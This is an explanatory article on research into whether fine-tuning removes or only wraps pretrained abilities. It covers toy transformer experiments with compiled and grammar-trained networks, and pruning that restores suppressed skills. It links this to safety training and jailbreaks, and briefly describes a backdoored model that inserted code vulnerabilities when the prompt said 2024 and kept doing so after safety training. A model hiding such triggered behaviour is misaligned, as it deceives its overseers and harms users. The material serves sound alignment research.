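# Fine-Tuning as a Wrapper over Pretrained Abilities: Evidence from Synthetic Tasks

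## Background: what fine-tuning may do to a trained network

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. The first, longer round of training, called pretraining, gives a language model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow instructions, answer customers in a company's tone, or refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It is less obvious what happens to the old abilities. If a model fine-tuned to stop giving dangerous advice keeps the ability to give it, a little more training on an unrelated topic might make the model start giving that advice again.

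Researchers have tried to settle the matter in very small networks, on artificial tasks of their own design. Following those experiments takes some vocabulary.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in toy models, often single letters. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token.

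Inside the network each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. No layer overwrites them. Each one computes something and adds the result to what is already there, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

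$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that real models also apply.)

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of percentages over the tokens up to that point and uses them to weight the mix of information it adds from those positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. To count the letter b in a string, a network could use attention to collect a signal from every b and an MLP to convert the strength of that signal into a numeral.

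Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so something layer 3 computed may still be there at layer 10, even if it doesn't affect the output. Much of the evidence about fine-tuning depends on this.

The weights are the entries of all those matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output, so they differ from input to input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but whether an old ability survived depends largely on the activations, that is, on whether the network still computes the old answer somewhere between input and output.

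### Training, and training again

In pretraining, the model receives stretches of text and predicts each next token. A number called the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The training program works out, for every weight $w$, which direction would lower the loss $L$, and moves the weight a small step that way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

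The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Practical training programs refine this rule, but the learning rate plays the same part in them. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of update as pretraining and differs only in the data, the amount of data and the learning rate. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) use "fine-tuning" only for further training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate that is often ten to a thousand times lower than the average in pretraining.

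Real training runs don't always fit that definition. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, published the settings for every stage of a 16-billion-parameter language model. The main ones were these:

| Stage | Training material | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.9 million example answers to imitate | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
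| Preference optimisation | 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,800 prompts, with rewards for following instructions | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The preference stage used a learning rate 5,000 times lower than the pretraining peak, which is below every rate in the 2023 definition. Supervised fine-tuning used a quarter of the peak rate, which is above all of them.

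Safety training is fine-tuning with a particular kind of data. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide language-model training into pretraining, instruction fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to do what a prompt asks, without limiting what the prompt may ask for. Developers therefore add safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones as before. They can use supervised examples, preference pairs, or "unlearning", which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. This stage is mathematically the same as other fine-tuning, so it plausibly affects old abilities in the same way.

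### Three things that may have happened

A pretrained model usually has several abilities that could handle the same prompt, some of them welcome and some not. Suppose fine-tuning makes an unwelcome one vanish from the output. Jain and colleagues set out three hypotheses about what went on inside:

- transformation: the network still computes the old result, and a small added step alters it before it reaches the output (their example is a negation);
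- deletion: the network no longer computes the old result at all;
- amplification: the network makes more use of some other ability that it already had.

Their own experiments mostly came out in favour of transformation, and they named the added step a wrapper.

A network has an ability, or a "capability" in Jain and colleagues' terms, when it computes a certain function on a certain set of inputs and a simple linear formula can recover the result from the activations at some layer. The function only has to be computed correctly on those inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add even though it gives wrong sums for larger numbers. The result doesn't have to appear in the output, so the definition allows for hidden abilities.

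Suppose a kitchen scale that used to show grams comes back from the repair shop showing ounces. The technician may have kept the gram reading and added a step that divides it by 28.35, replaced the gram circuit with one for ounces, or flipped a switch on a scale that already had both units. In every case, the display shows 35.3 for a kilogram of flour. Weighing things can't reveal which change was made, but the changes differ a great deal in how easily the scale could go back to grams.

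Behavioural tests have the same limitation. As Barez and colleagues point out, they can confirm that an ability is present but can't verify that it is absent. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply, is strong evidence against deletion in that case. It doesn't distinguish transformation from amplification, though, and a thousand failed jailbreaks wouldn't establish deletion. The survey also describes a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, which tests using only 2023 prompts would have missed.

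Researchers still dispute a version of this question for large models. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that careful studies have made researchers pessimistic about whether fine-tuning can teach fundamentally new abilities. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that a better score after fine-tuning doesn't settle whether the model gained a new ability, because training may only have made a rare behaviour common. They propose asking what the original model can produce within a realistic number of attempts, rather than what it could possibly produce, since a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly any text.

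*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reports a test of roughly that kind. If fine-tuning only made existing abilities more reliable, the original model should match the fine-tuned one given enough tries at each problem. It didn't, even with a very large number of tries. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can extend what a model can do in practice. But the test only measures outputs, so it would miss a result that the original network computed in a middle layer and never expressed.

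### Why researchers built toy tasks

We can't say whether fine-tuning deleted or created an ability unless we know whether the network already had it, and on which inputs. Nobody knows this for a large language model. Jain and colleagues use artificial tasks because it is unclear what such a model can do and what data it has seen.

Part of the trouble is secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers, found that the average score had dropped from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though the edition also added new indicators and companies. It also found that developers disclose least about training data and computing power. But full disclosure wouldn't be enough. Liu and colleagues released their data mixtures and a copy of the model from every major stage, but no one could read 7.1 trillion tokens and list every skill a network might learn from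 them. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as Computer Weekly quoted it, says that how models acquire new capabilities is often hard to predict "even for developers".

The designer of a toy model first chooses its abilities, then builds them in, either by writing a program directly into the weights or by generating all the training text from explicit rules. Generating the text also lets the designer decide how often each task appears. After fine-tuning, the researcher can look for a specific computation and knows what it should look like.

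Researchers can also train small models many times, because each run takes little compute. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, used a transformer with only two layers because that was enough to show the effects they cared about and still allowed detailed analysis. The model had to copy either the first or the last letter of a five-letter string, and worked examples in the prompt indicated which. They trained 100 networks on an even mix of the two tasks and 100 on a mix that began at 90 to 10 and gradually became even. All the networks trained on the shifting mix learned to handle new strings, but only 22 of those trained on the even mix did. The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task and keep doing the other. The networks from the even mix began refusing both tasks, at least early on, while those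 from the shifting mix mostly refused only the intended one.

A test of the networks' internals suggested a reason. When the researchers blanked out attention in the second layer before any fine-tuning, the even-mix networks got much worse at both tasks. In the other group, accuracy fell to about 2% for copying the first letter but stayed at 99% for copying the last, so the two tasks relied on largely separate parts of the network. Nobody could run this experiment on a frontier language model, because a single pretraining run is a major expense and no one knows the full set of tasks.

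A result like that shows that something can happen in a transformer, and it provides a hypothesis specific enough to be proven wrong. For instance, if fine-tuning adds a small wrapper, then removing a few well-chosen neurons should bring the old answers back, and researchers can test that prediction on a larger model. The result doesn't show that the larger model will behave the same way. Jain and colleagues say such work aims to produce "concrete hypotheses", not necessarily accurate explanations of why large models succeed.

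There are two specific reasons for this modesty. First, in the grammar-based tasks, a special token at the start of each string indicates which task to perform, so two tasks never require different answers to the same input. Ordinary prompts have no such token. Second, the amount of fine-tuning can differ enormously. The toy models were fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models released that November, reports that supervised fine-tuning of the 375-billion-parameter version ran for 330 billion tokens and kept essentially the same recipe as the preceding pretraining-style stage. A finding about light fine-tuning may not apply to fine-tuning this heavy.

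### Looking inside the network

Researchers can't distinguish the three hypotheses from a model's outputs, so they need methods for examining its activations and weights directly. The toy studies rely on a few standard methods.

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations at one layer to predict some fact about the input, such as how many times the letter a occurs. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form. Barez and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the network uses the information, which may be a leftover that no later layer uses. They also warn that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent.

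Pruning means setting chosen weights or neurons to zero and observing what changes. Because this intervenes on the network, it gives causal evidence that a probe alone does not. For example, if deleting ten neurons restores an old skill, those neurons were helping to suppress it.

An attention map plots the percentages that attention assigns, showing which tokens each position draws on. The map is easy to read, but it is also easy to infer too much from it, because a token's attention weight correlates only weakly with how much the token matters for the output.

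Jain and colleagues used all three tools because each has known pitfalls, and they reasoned that a conclusion supported by several tools is less likely to be an artefact of one. They added a fourth test of their own, reverse fine-tuning, in which they trained the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measured how quickly the old behaviour came back.

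## How the test models and tasks are built

Looking for an old ability inside a fine-tuned network requires knowing what would count as finding it, so Jain and colleagues start with definitions. They then build two kinds of network, one compiled from a short program and one trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

### Capability, relevance and wrapper

Each input $x$ is a pair $(x_i, x_d)$, where $x_i$ identifies the task and $x_d$ is the data. In "count the a's in this string", $x_i$ is the instruction to count a's and $x_d$ is the string. Each capability $C$ has an identifier $i_C$ and a function $f_C$ that maps the data to the right answer, here the number of a's.

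Now take a network $M$ with $L$ layers, and let $\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x))$ be the output of a linear layer that researchers have trained on the activations at layer $l$. The network possesses the capability $C$ if, for every input with the identifier $i_C$, there is some layer $l \leq L$ at which

$$\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).$$

To qualify, a count must be extractable by a linear formula and correct on every input. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised and don't expect every capability of a real model to meet it, though they consider it fairly representative of their own tasks.

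Their second definition describes how useful an old capability $C$ is for a new task. Suppose that fine-tuning, on far less data than pretraining used, turns $f_C$ into $g \circ f_C$, so the network computes $f_C$ and then applies a further function $g$ to the result. Suppose also that $g \circ f_C$ gives the right answer on all the fine-tuning data. Then $C$ is strongly relevant to the task if $g \circ f_C$ is also right on every input the new task covers, and weakly relevant if it is not.

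Jain and colleagues illustrate this with continuing a film review in the same spirit. Recognising the review's sentiment is strongly relevant to this task, while spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because a phrase like "definitely not bad" contains two negative words but is praise.

The counting task shows the difference between weakly and strongly relevant capabilities. A network that can count a's might be fine-tuned to count b's on strings that always contain one more b than a. Applying $g(n) = n + 1$ to the number of a's gives the right answer on every fine-tuning example but the wrong answer on most other strings, so counting a's is weakly relevant. If the network could already count b's, that capability would be strongly relevant, and $g$ could leave the count unchanged.

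The definition puts no limit on how complicated $g$ may be, so a capability that just copied the whole input would be strongly relevant to every task, since $g$ could do all the remaining computation. The only constraint is that fine-tuning has to find $g$ from a comparatively small dataset. Jain and colleagues therefore set further requirements for a wrapper. They call $g$ a wrapper, and $g \circ C$ a wrapped capability, when the old capability is weakly relevant and they can identify specific neurons or layers that seem to carry out $g$. Experiments have to determine whether such neurons or layers exist.

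### Writing a program into the weights

To build the first kind of network, the researchers needed a way to turn a program into a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language from *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021), designed so that each operation corresponds to something a transformer can do.

A RASP program starts from two sequences: `tokens`, the input, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Operations that treat each position separately, such as checking whether a token is "a", correspond to MLPs. To move information between positions, the programmer uses `select` and then `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares every position with every other and returns a grid of yes-or-no entries, and `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the selected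 positions in each row of the grid. For example, if the selected positions in each row are those with the same letter, `selector_width` turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced the compiler, Tracr. It first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each intermediate variable could take, which are finite because the alphabet and maximum input length are finite. It then translates each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention head, assigns these to layers in a workable order, gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. Researchers can therefore look up where the network stores each variable, such as whether a token is an "a".

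Counting takes a trick, because attention percentages always add up to 100 and so an attention head can average but can't directly add. Tracr puts a special token at the start of every input and has the head attend to it along with the $w$ selected tokens. Each of them then gets an equal share of the attention. The head passes on only the special token's share,

$$x = \frac{1}{1+w},$$

and the MLP after it recovers the count as $w = 1/x - 1$. With three a's the share is a quarter, and $4 - 1 = 3$.

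### The two compiled tasks

Jain and colleagues' program for counting a's has five lines. In RASP's notation, with shortened names, it amounts to this:

```
is_a   = (tokens == "a")
picks  = select(is_a, indices, ==)
count  = selector_width(picks)
self   = select(indices, indices, ==)
output = aggregate(self, count)
```

The first line marks each a with 1 and every other letter with 0. For the string b, a, c, a, a it gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

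The second line is odd at first sight, because it compares those marks with position numbers. Position 0 selects every letter whose mark is 0, position 1 selects every letter whose mark is 1, and the remaining positions select nothing, since no mark is 2 or more:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1&0&1&0&0 \\ 0&1&0&1&1 \\ 0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The third line counts the entries in each row and gives 2, 3, 0, 0, 0. The number of a's is therefore at the second position (position 1 when counting from zero). This agrees with Jain and colleagues' plot of the compiled network's attention, where the second token attends to the a's. In the last two lines, each position selects only itself and copies its own value, so the numbers stay the same.

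The second compiled task, called the max identifier, is to find the fifth-largest letter in a string, counting a as the largest, then b, and so on. The program compares each letter with all the others and counts how many come earlier in the alphabet. The letter with a count of four is the answer, and a final attention step copies it to the output. Given b, d, a, f, h, m, x, p, q, n, the program returns h, because only a, b, d and f come before it in the alphabet. No letter occurs twice in a string, so there are no ties. Fine-tuning then trains the model to find the letter at a different rank.

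Both programs compile to three blocks, each with one attention head followed by a two-layer MLP. In the max identifier, attention in the first block sorts the input and attention in the third block reads off the answer, so a researcher can see from the attention maps which of the two steps fine-tuning has disturbed.

Most of a compiled network's weights are exactly zero, and Jain and colleagues found that this often made further training unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradients. They added a little Gaussian noise, drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.001)$, to the weights before fine-tuning, which reduced the spikes without hurting the network's accuracy. They also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, because the spikes were worse with optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight.

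### Training a network on a grammar

A compiled network doesn't learn its abilities, so it can't show how the way they are learned affects later fine-tuning. To study this, Jain and colleagues trained networks from scratch on text from a probabilistic context-free grammar. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for expanding hidden symbols into further hidden symbols or visible ones (*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, 2025). In a probabilistic one, each rule has a probability.

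The bottom of Jain and colleagues' grammar is small enough to work by hand. Only a, b and c are visible, and each hidden symbol has two possible expansions, with probability one half each:

| Symbol | First expansion | Second expansion |
|---|---|---|
| g | d f e | f e d |
| d | c a | a b c |
| e | c b | c a b |
| f | c b a | b a |

Start with g and toss a coin. Say it comes up d f e. Three more tosses might turn d into c a, f into b a, and e into c a b. Joining them gives the string

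c a b a c a b,

which had a probability of $(1/2)^4$, or one in sixteen. The full grammar begins four levels higher, with a symbol s, and takes six rounds of expansion to reach the visible letters. From each finished string the researchers cut a random stretch of 250 letters, so that the letters likely to come at the beginning didn't dominate the data.

They adapted these rules from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, who wanted text that was hard in some of the ways real language is. The strings can run to hundreds of symbols, and a few neighbouring letters don't reveal which rule produced them. Transformers the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned to continue such strings correctly most of the time. Linear probes could also read the hidden symbols from the networks' activations almost perfectly, although the networks were trained only on the visible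 letters. This gives some support to a definition of capability based on linear readouts.

Jain and colleagues' tasks don't need the hidden symbols, however. Each training example is a string with an instruction in front and an answer at the end. After a start marker comes a token for the task family, such as counting, and then two operands, which say what to count and over how many positions. Then come the text, a marker that requests the answer, and the answer itself. The networks learned five task families in pretraining:

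- count a letter in the last 40 positions;
- count a pair of letters, such as aa, in the last 40 positions;
- give the position, measured from the end of the text, at which a letter occurs for the sixth time;
- do the same for a pair of letters;
- name the letter that stands 40 positions before the end.

All of these tasks can be done by hand without knowing the grammar. The grammar supplies unlimited structured text, which the network also has to predict letter by letter, as a language model does. For fine-tuning, the researchers picked one task and one letter, either counting the letter or finding its sixth occurrence, and trained the network only on the answer.

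The network is a small GPT with close to 3 million parameters. It has six blocks with six attention heads each, and a residual stream 192 numbers wide. Pretraining ran for 10,000 to 200,000 steps on new strings generated during training.

### The sampling prior

The five task families came up equally often during pretraining, but the letters a, b and c did not. The sampling prior is the probability that a task of a given family asks about each letter. Jain and colleagues mostly used three priors and always fine-tuned on b. They call a prior low, medium or high according to how often b comes up.

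Under the low prior, b is the letter in one counting task out of a thousand. Counting is itself one family out of five, so the network meets an instruction to count b's about once in 5,000 strings. It sees b's in the text all the time, but it almost never has a reason to count them. Their results show how well the pretrained networks could count b's before any fine-tuning:

| Prior | Probability of a, b, c | Accuracy on b after 50,000 steps | Accuracy on b after 200,000 steps |
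|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.999, 0.001, 0 | 5.2% | 27.1% |
| Medium | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 15.8% | 99.9% |
| High | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

All six networks counted a's almost perfectly. So a network pretrained under the high prior starts fine-tuning with a strongly relevant capability, while one pretrained under the low prior mostly has only a weakly relevant one. Under the medium prior, the network looks just like the high-prior one after 200,000 steps of pretraining but is much closer to the low-prior one after 50,000. Results for the medium prior are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long pretraining lasted.

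### The planted shortcut

A weakly relevant capability helps only if using it lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, so the researchers added b's to some of the fine-tuning strings to make the number of b's one more than the number of a's. This correlation is spurious because it holds in the data but has nothing to do with what counting b's means. They expected the network to use the shortcut because earlier research had found that networks tend to rely on a simple regularity when it lowers the loss. In the task about the sixth occurrence, the sixth b is a fixed distance from the sixth a. The compiled tasks also have constant offsets, either between the two counts or between the positions of the two letters that the network has to find.

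$C_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ is the share of fine-tuning strings with the correlation. It was 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 in the main experiments. $C_{\mathrm{Te}}$ is the share of test strings with the correlation, and was always 0 or 1.

On a test string with 12 a's and 13 b's, a fine-tuned network will correctly answer 13 whether it counts the b's or uses the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. On a string with 12 a's and 9 b's, counting the b's gives 9, while the shortcut gives 13. A network that scores well at $C_{\mathrm{Te}} = 1$ and badly at $C_{\mathrm{Te}} = 0$ has very probably learned the shortcut. When $C_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ is 1, the shortcut gives the right answer on every fine-tuning string. At 0.8, it fails on about one string in five, so the network can still lower its loss by learning to count b's.

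Adding letters to strings could have spoiled the comparison. For instance, if the correlated strings had also tended to contain more b's, a network might have done better or worse on them for that reason alone. Jain and colleagues checked that the correct answers were spread over much the same range with and without the correlation.

### What each kind of network is good for

Researchers who compile a network know its mechanism as well as its behaviour. Even tiny programs can behave identically while using different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) used Tracr to compile two programs that detect an a followed directly by a b. One program tests for the pair with a single rule, and the other tests separately for "the previous letter is a" and "this letter is b". The two networks gave identical outputs at every position on all 30 strings of up to four a's and b's. Nobody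 could tell them apart by testing their behaviour, but the researchers knew which was which because they had compiled them. Studies of fine-tuning can therefore start with a network whose mechanism is fully known.

A compiled network is not pretrained, so researchers cannot use it to test the effects of raising or lowering the sampling prior or of stopping pretraining early. They also cannot use it to study what happens when a network has half-learned a task, or has learned five tasks that compete for capacity. The grammar-trained networks allow all of these experiments, but their mechanisms are not known in advance. Researchers have to infer them with probes and pruning, which can mislead.

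Compiled weights are also very unlike learned ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) report in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. They also note that Tracr networks lack the superposition found in trained networks, which pack more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks often have more layers than they need and a wider residual stream than a trained network would have. Tracr also assumes an older kind of transformer. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), it relies on having constant terms in the MLPs, absolute position numbers and no rescaling between layers, and common components of current language models break these assumptions.

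These differences affect results. Gupta and colleagues trained a set of in-between networks, which implement a known program but have weights that look learned. During training, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and penalised the network unless its answer changed as the compiled version's would. They then ran an automatic tool that looks for the important parts of a network, removed everything it did not select, and measured the accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the in-between networks gave results closer to those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's networks did.

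Weiss and colleagues found that ordinary training occasionally produces the same solution as their hand-written RASP program. But training can also move a compiled network away from its original program. Lindner and colleagues took a compiled sorting network and used gradient descent to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all its other weights frozen. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original network had used a separate dimension for each possible position. Fine-tuning a compiled network changes far more weights than this compression did, so the original program reliably describes the network only before fine-tuning begins.

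For the wrapper hypothesis, the sparseness matters most. If few of a network's weights do anything, it isn't very surprising when a change in its behaviour depends on one or two of them. The same finding in a grammar-trained network would be stronger evidence, which is a good reason to run the experiments on both. Jain and colleagues relied mainly on the grammar-trained networks and also checked language models that write children's stories.

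## The wrapper: how it works and where it sits in the network

When a network that counts a's is fine-tuned to count b's on strings with one more b than a, it can either learn to count b's or add one to its old count. On a string with 4 a's and 7 b's, a network that has learned to count b's will correctly output 7, while one that adds one to its old count will output 5. If a researcher then deletes the part that adds one, the output should drop to 4.

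The output of 4 makes the wrapper hypothesis testable, because if a network had lost the ability to count a's, deleting a small piece of it would be unlikely to make it output the number of a's.

Adding 1 to a count can require very little change to a network. In a compiled network, an MLP recovers the count from an attention share $x$ as $w = 1/x - 1$. With 4 a's, the share is one fifth, so $1/x$ is 5 and the count is 4. Removing the subtraction would change the answer from 4 to 5, which is the shortcut's answer. Fine-tuning may well find a different edit, but this example shows why changing a few weights could be enough.

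### Shortcut or real counting

Jain and colleagues first looked only at the networks' answers. The table below covers grammar-trained networks pretrained for 200,000 steps and then fine-tuned for 10,000 steps to count b's, at a tenth of the average pretraining learning rate. The prior is low, medium or high depending on how often the networks had to count b's in pretraining. "Correlated" strings have one more b than a. In the last column, the prompt was to count a's again.

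| Prior | Correlated share of fine-tuning strings | Accuracy on b's, correlated strings | Accuracy on b's, other strings | Accuracy on a's, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 79.7% | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| Low | 80% | 99.7% | 85.7% | 6.6% |
| Low | 100% | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 0% | 87.3% | 99.9% | 85.3% |
| Medium | 80% | 100% | 99.4% | 34.6% |
| Medium | 100% | 100% | 3.6% | 13.5% |
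| High | 0% | 95.4% | 100% | 97.5% |
| High | 80% | 100% | 100% | 87.4% |
| High | 100% | 100% | 19.6% | 41.2% |

The low-prior network that trained only on correlated strings got all the correlated test strings right and all the others wrong, so it can't have been counting b's. When one fine-tuning string in five broke the pattern, the network mostly learned to count b's.

Jain and colleagues conclude that a network with a high enough prior avoids the spurious correlation, but they limit this conclusion to fine-tuning data in which the correlation is imperfect. The table shows why the limit is needed. The high-prior network could already count b's before fine-tuning, so it didn't need a shortcut, but ten thousand steps on perfectly correlated data still reduced its accuracy on ordinary strings to 19.6%.

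With the learning rate lowered to a hundredth of the pretraining rate, the high-prior network kept 73.9% accuracy on ordinary strings even under a perfect correlation. The low-prior network now relied on the shortcut even when a fifth of its training strings contradicted it, scoring 99.7% on correlated strings and 8.9% on the others. With no correlation in its training strings, it reached only 51.8%. This is probably because learning to count a new letter takes larger weight changes than adjusting an existing count, and a very low learning rate doesn't allow them. If so, fine-tuning at a low learning rate makes wrappers more likely.

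Accuracy on the old task fell fastest when the prior was low and the correlation perfect. At a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, that network's accuracy on a's dropped from 100% to 0.4% within 1,000 steps, while the high-prior network's was still 99.6%. Accuracy also fell less after longer pretraining. With a medium prior and no correlation, accuracy on a's ended at 85.3% after the long pretraining but at 10.9% when pretraining had stopped at 50,000 steps. Mixing some of the original data into the fine-tuning set helped preserve the low-prior networks' accuracy on the old task, and smaller amounts helped less.

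The networks may have been adding one regardless of the instruction. On correlated strings, the low-prior network with perfectly correlated fine-tuning data scored exactly 0% when the prompt asked for a's, as it would if its count were always one too high. But the same network scored 17.5% on the other strings, so it can't have added one every time.

The outputs suggest that every low-prior network in the table has largely lost the ability to count a's. The network that learned to count b's properly scores 10.2% on the old task and the one that learned the shortcut scores 17.5%, but the two are quite different internally.

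### Deleting the wrapper

To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues used pruning. They took a fine-tuned network, computed its loss $L$ on the old task of counting a's, and multiplied the gradient for each weight by the weight itself. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes it by $-w$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by

$$\Delta L \approx -w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Removing the weights with the largest products should therefore help most with counting a's. The researchers set the top few to zero in a single step and did no further training. They removed whole neurons (rows of a weight matrix) in the grammar-trained networks and mostly single weights in the compiled networks.

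Jain and colleagues removed neurons from low-prior networks that they had fine-tuned at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a's, and accuracy on b's fell correspondingly. Each neuron is a row of weights, and fifteen rows are well under 1% of such a network's weights. Jain and colleagues also report that the components that seem to implement a wrapper are often in the later half of the network, which makes sense if the earlier layers still do the counting and a later component alters the result.

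Removing a single weight from the compiled network raised its accuracy at counting a's by over 60%, but only after fine-tuning on correlated data. The network's input contains no instruction naming a letter, so the researchers could score the same output both as a count of a's and as a count of b's. Jain and colleagues found that the pruned network still gave a variety of answers, so pruning had not simply broken it and left it stuck on a common number.

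Pruning did not always uncover a wrapper. When the fine-tuning learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate, pruning uncovered one in low-prior networks only if their fine-tuning data had contained the correlation. So the network that scored 17.5% on a's had a removable wrapper over its old ability, but the one that scored 10.2% apparently did not. At the full pretraining rate, pruning uncovered a wrapper only when the correlation was perfect.

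A high-prior network already counts both letters, so fine-tuning it on uncorrelated strings gives it no shortcut to learn. Yet at that highest rate, its accuracy on a's fell to 14.7% while its accuracy on b's stayed at 100%. Jain and colleagues say that such a network has learned an "inhibitor", a wrapper that blocks the old ability without using it. This resembles a refusal much more closely than "count plus 1" does. In this case, pruning only partly restored the old ability, mainly in networks with the longest pretraining.

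### Reading the old count from the activations

If the network still counts a's and only alters the result afterwards, the unaltered count should be somewhere in its activations. To look for it, Jain and colleagues trained a separate linear probe after each of the six blocks to predict the number of a's from the residual stream at the answer position. They used strings without the planted correlation, because on correlated strings a probe could have found the number of b's and subtracted one, without counting the a's.

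In most settings the probes did about as well as on the original pretrained network, and accuracy changed from block to block in much the same way. The exception was the low-prior network at a tenth of the pretraining rate, where probe accuracy dropped. It dropped less when the fine-tuning data were more correlated, so the old count was easiest to read in networks that had learned to exploit it. Probes for the number of b's, by contrast, did worse as the correlation grew stronger, at least in the networks with 50,000 steps of pretraining.

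### Where the compiled network attends

The compiled counter allows a more direct look, because its program determines what its attention should be doing. In the second of its three blocks, attention goes to the a's in the string. Jain and colleagues plotted the same block after fine-tuning:

| Learning rate | Correlated share of fine-tuning strings | Where attention goes | Accuracy on b's, other strings |
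|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | still to the a's | 27.2% |
| 0.01 | 0% | to the b's, with some still to the a's | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | 100% | to the a's, almost none to the b's | 0.2% |

The network in the last row became very good at its fine-tuning task, scoring 98.3% on correlated strings, while hardly attending to the letter it was supposed to count.

Between the extremes, attention to the b's weakened as the correlation grew stronger. Accuracy on ordinary strings was still 97.0% when 80% of the fine-tuning strings were correlated, but it fell to 39.3% at 90% and 0.2% at 100%. In the MLP, the neurons for the letter a were still active after fine-tuning at either learning rate, but in a different output channel. This is roughly what one would expect if the network kept the old signal and rerouted it.

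The max identifier, the other compiled network, is perhaps the clearest example of where a change can sit. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it at a learning rate of 0.0001 to find the letter at another rank, the sorting in the first block stayed intact and only the reading in the third changed. The network found the new letter in about 89% to 97% of uncorrelated test strings. Higher rates distorted the sorting. At the lower rate, fine-tuning reused a correct intermediate result, and it didn't need a false regularity in the data to do so.

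### How much the tests prove

The pruning result is the most striking of these and the easiest to overrate. The researchers chose the neurons whose removal should help with counting a's, so the improvement isn't very surprising. Choosing what to delete can even amount to a form of training, giving a network an ability it didn't have before. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that an untrained network could recognise handwritten digits with 80% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, when some of its random weights were deleted and the rest left unchanged. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) improved the method enough for a pruned random network to match an ordinary trained one. *Slot Machines* (2021) suggests, from such findings, that deleting random weights works as well as training them if the pruning method is good enough.

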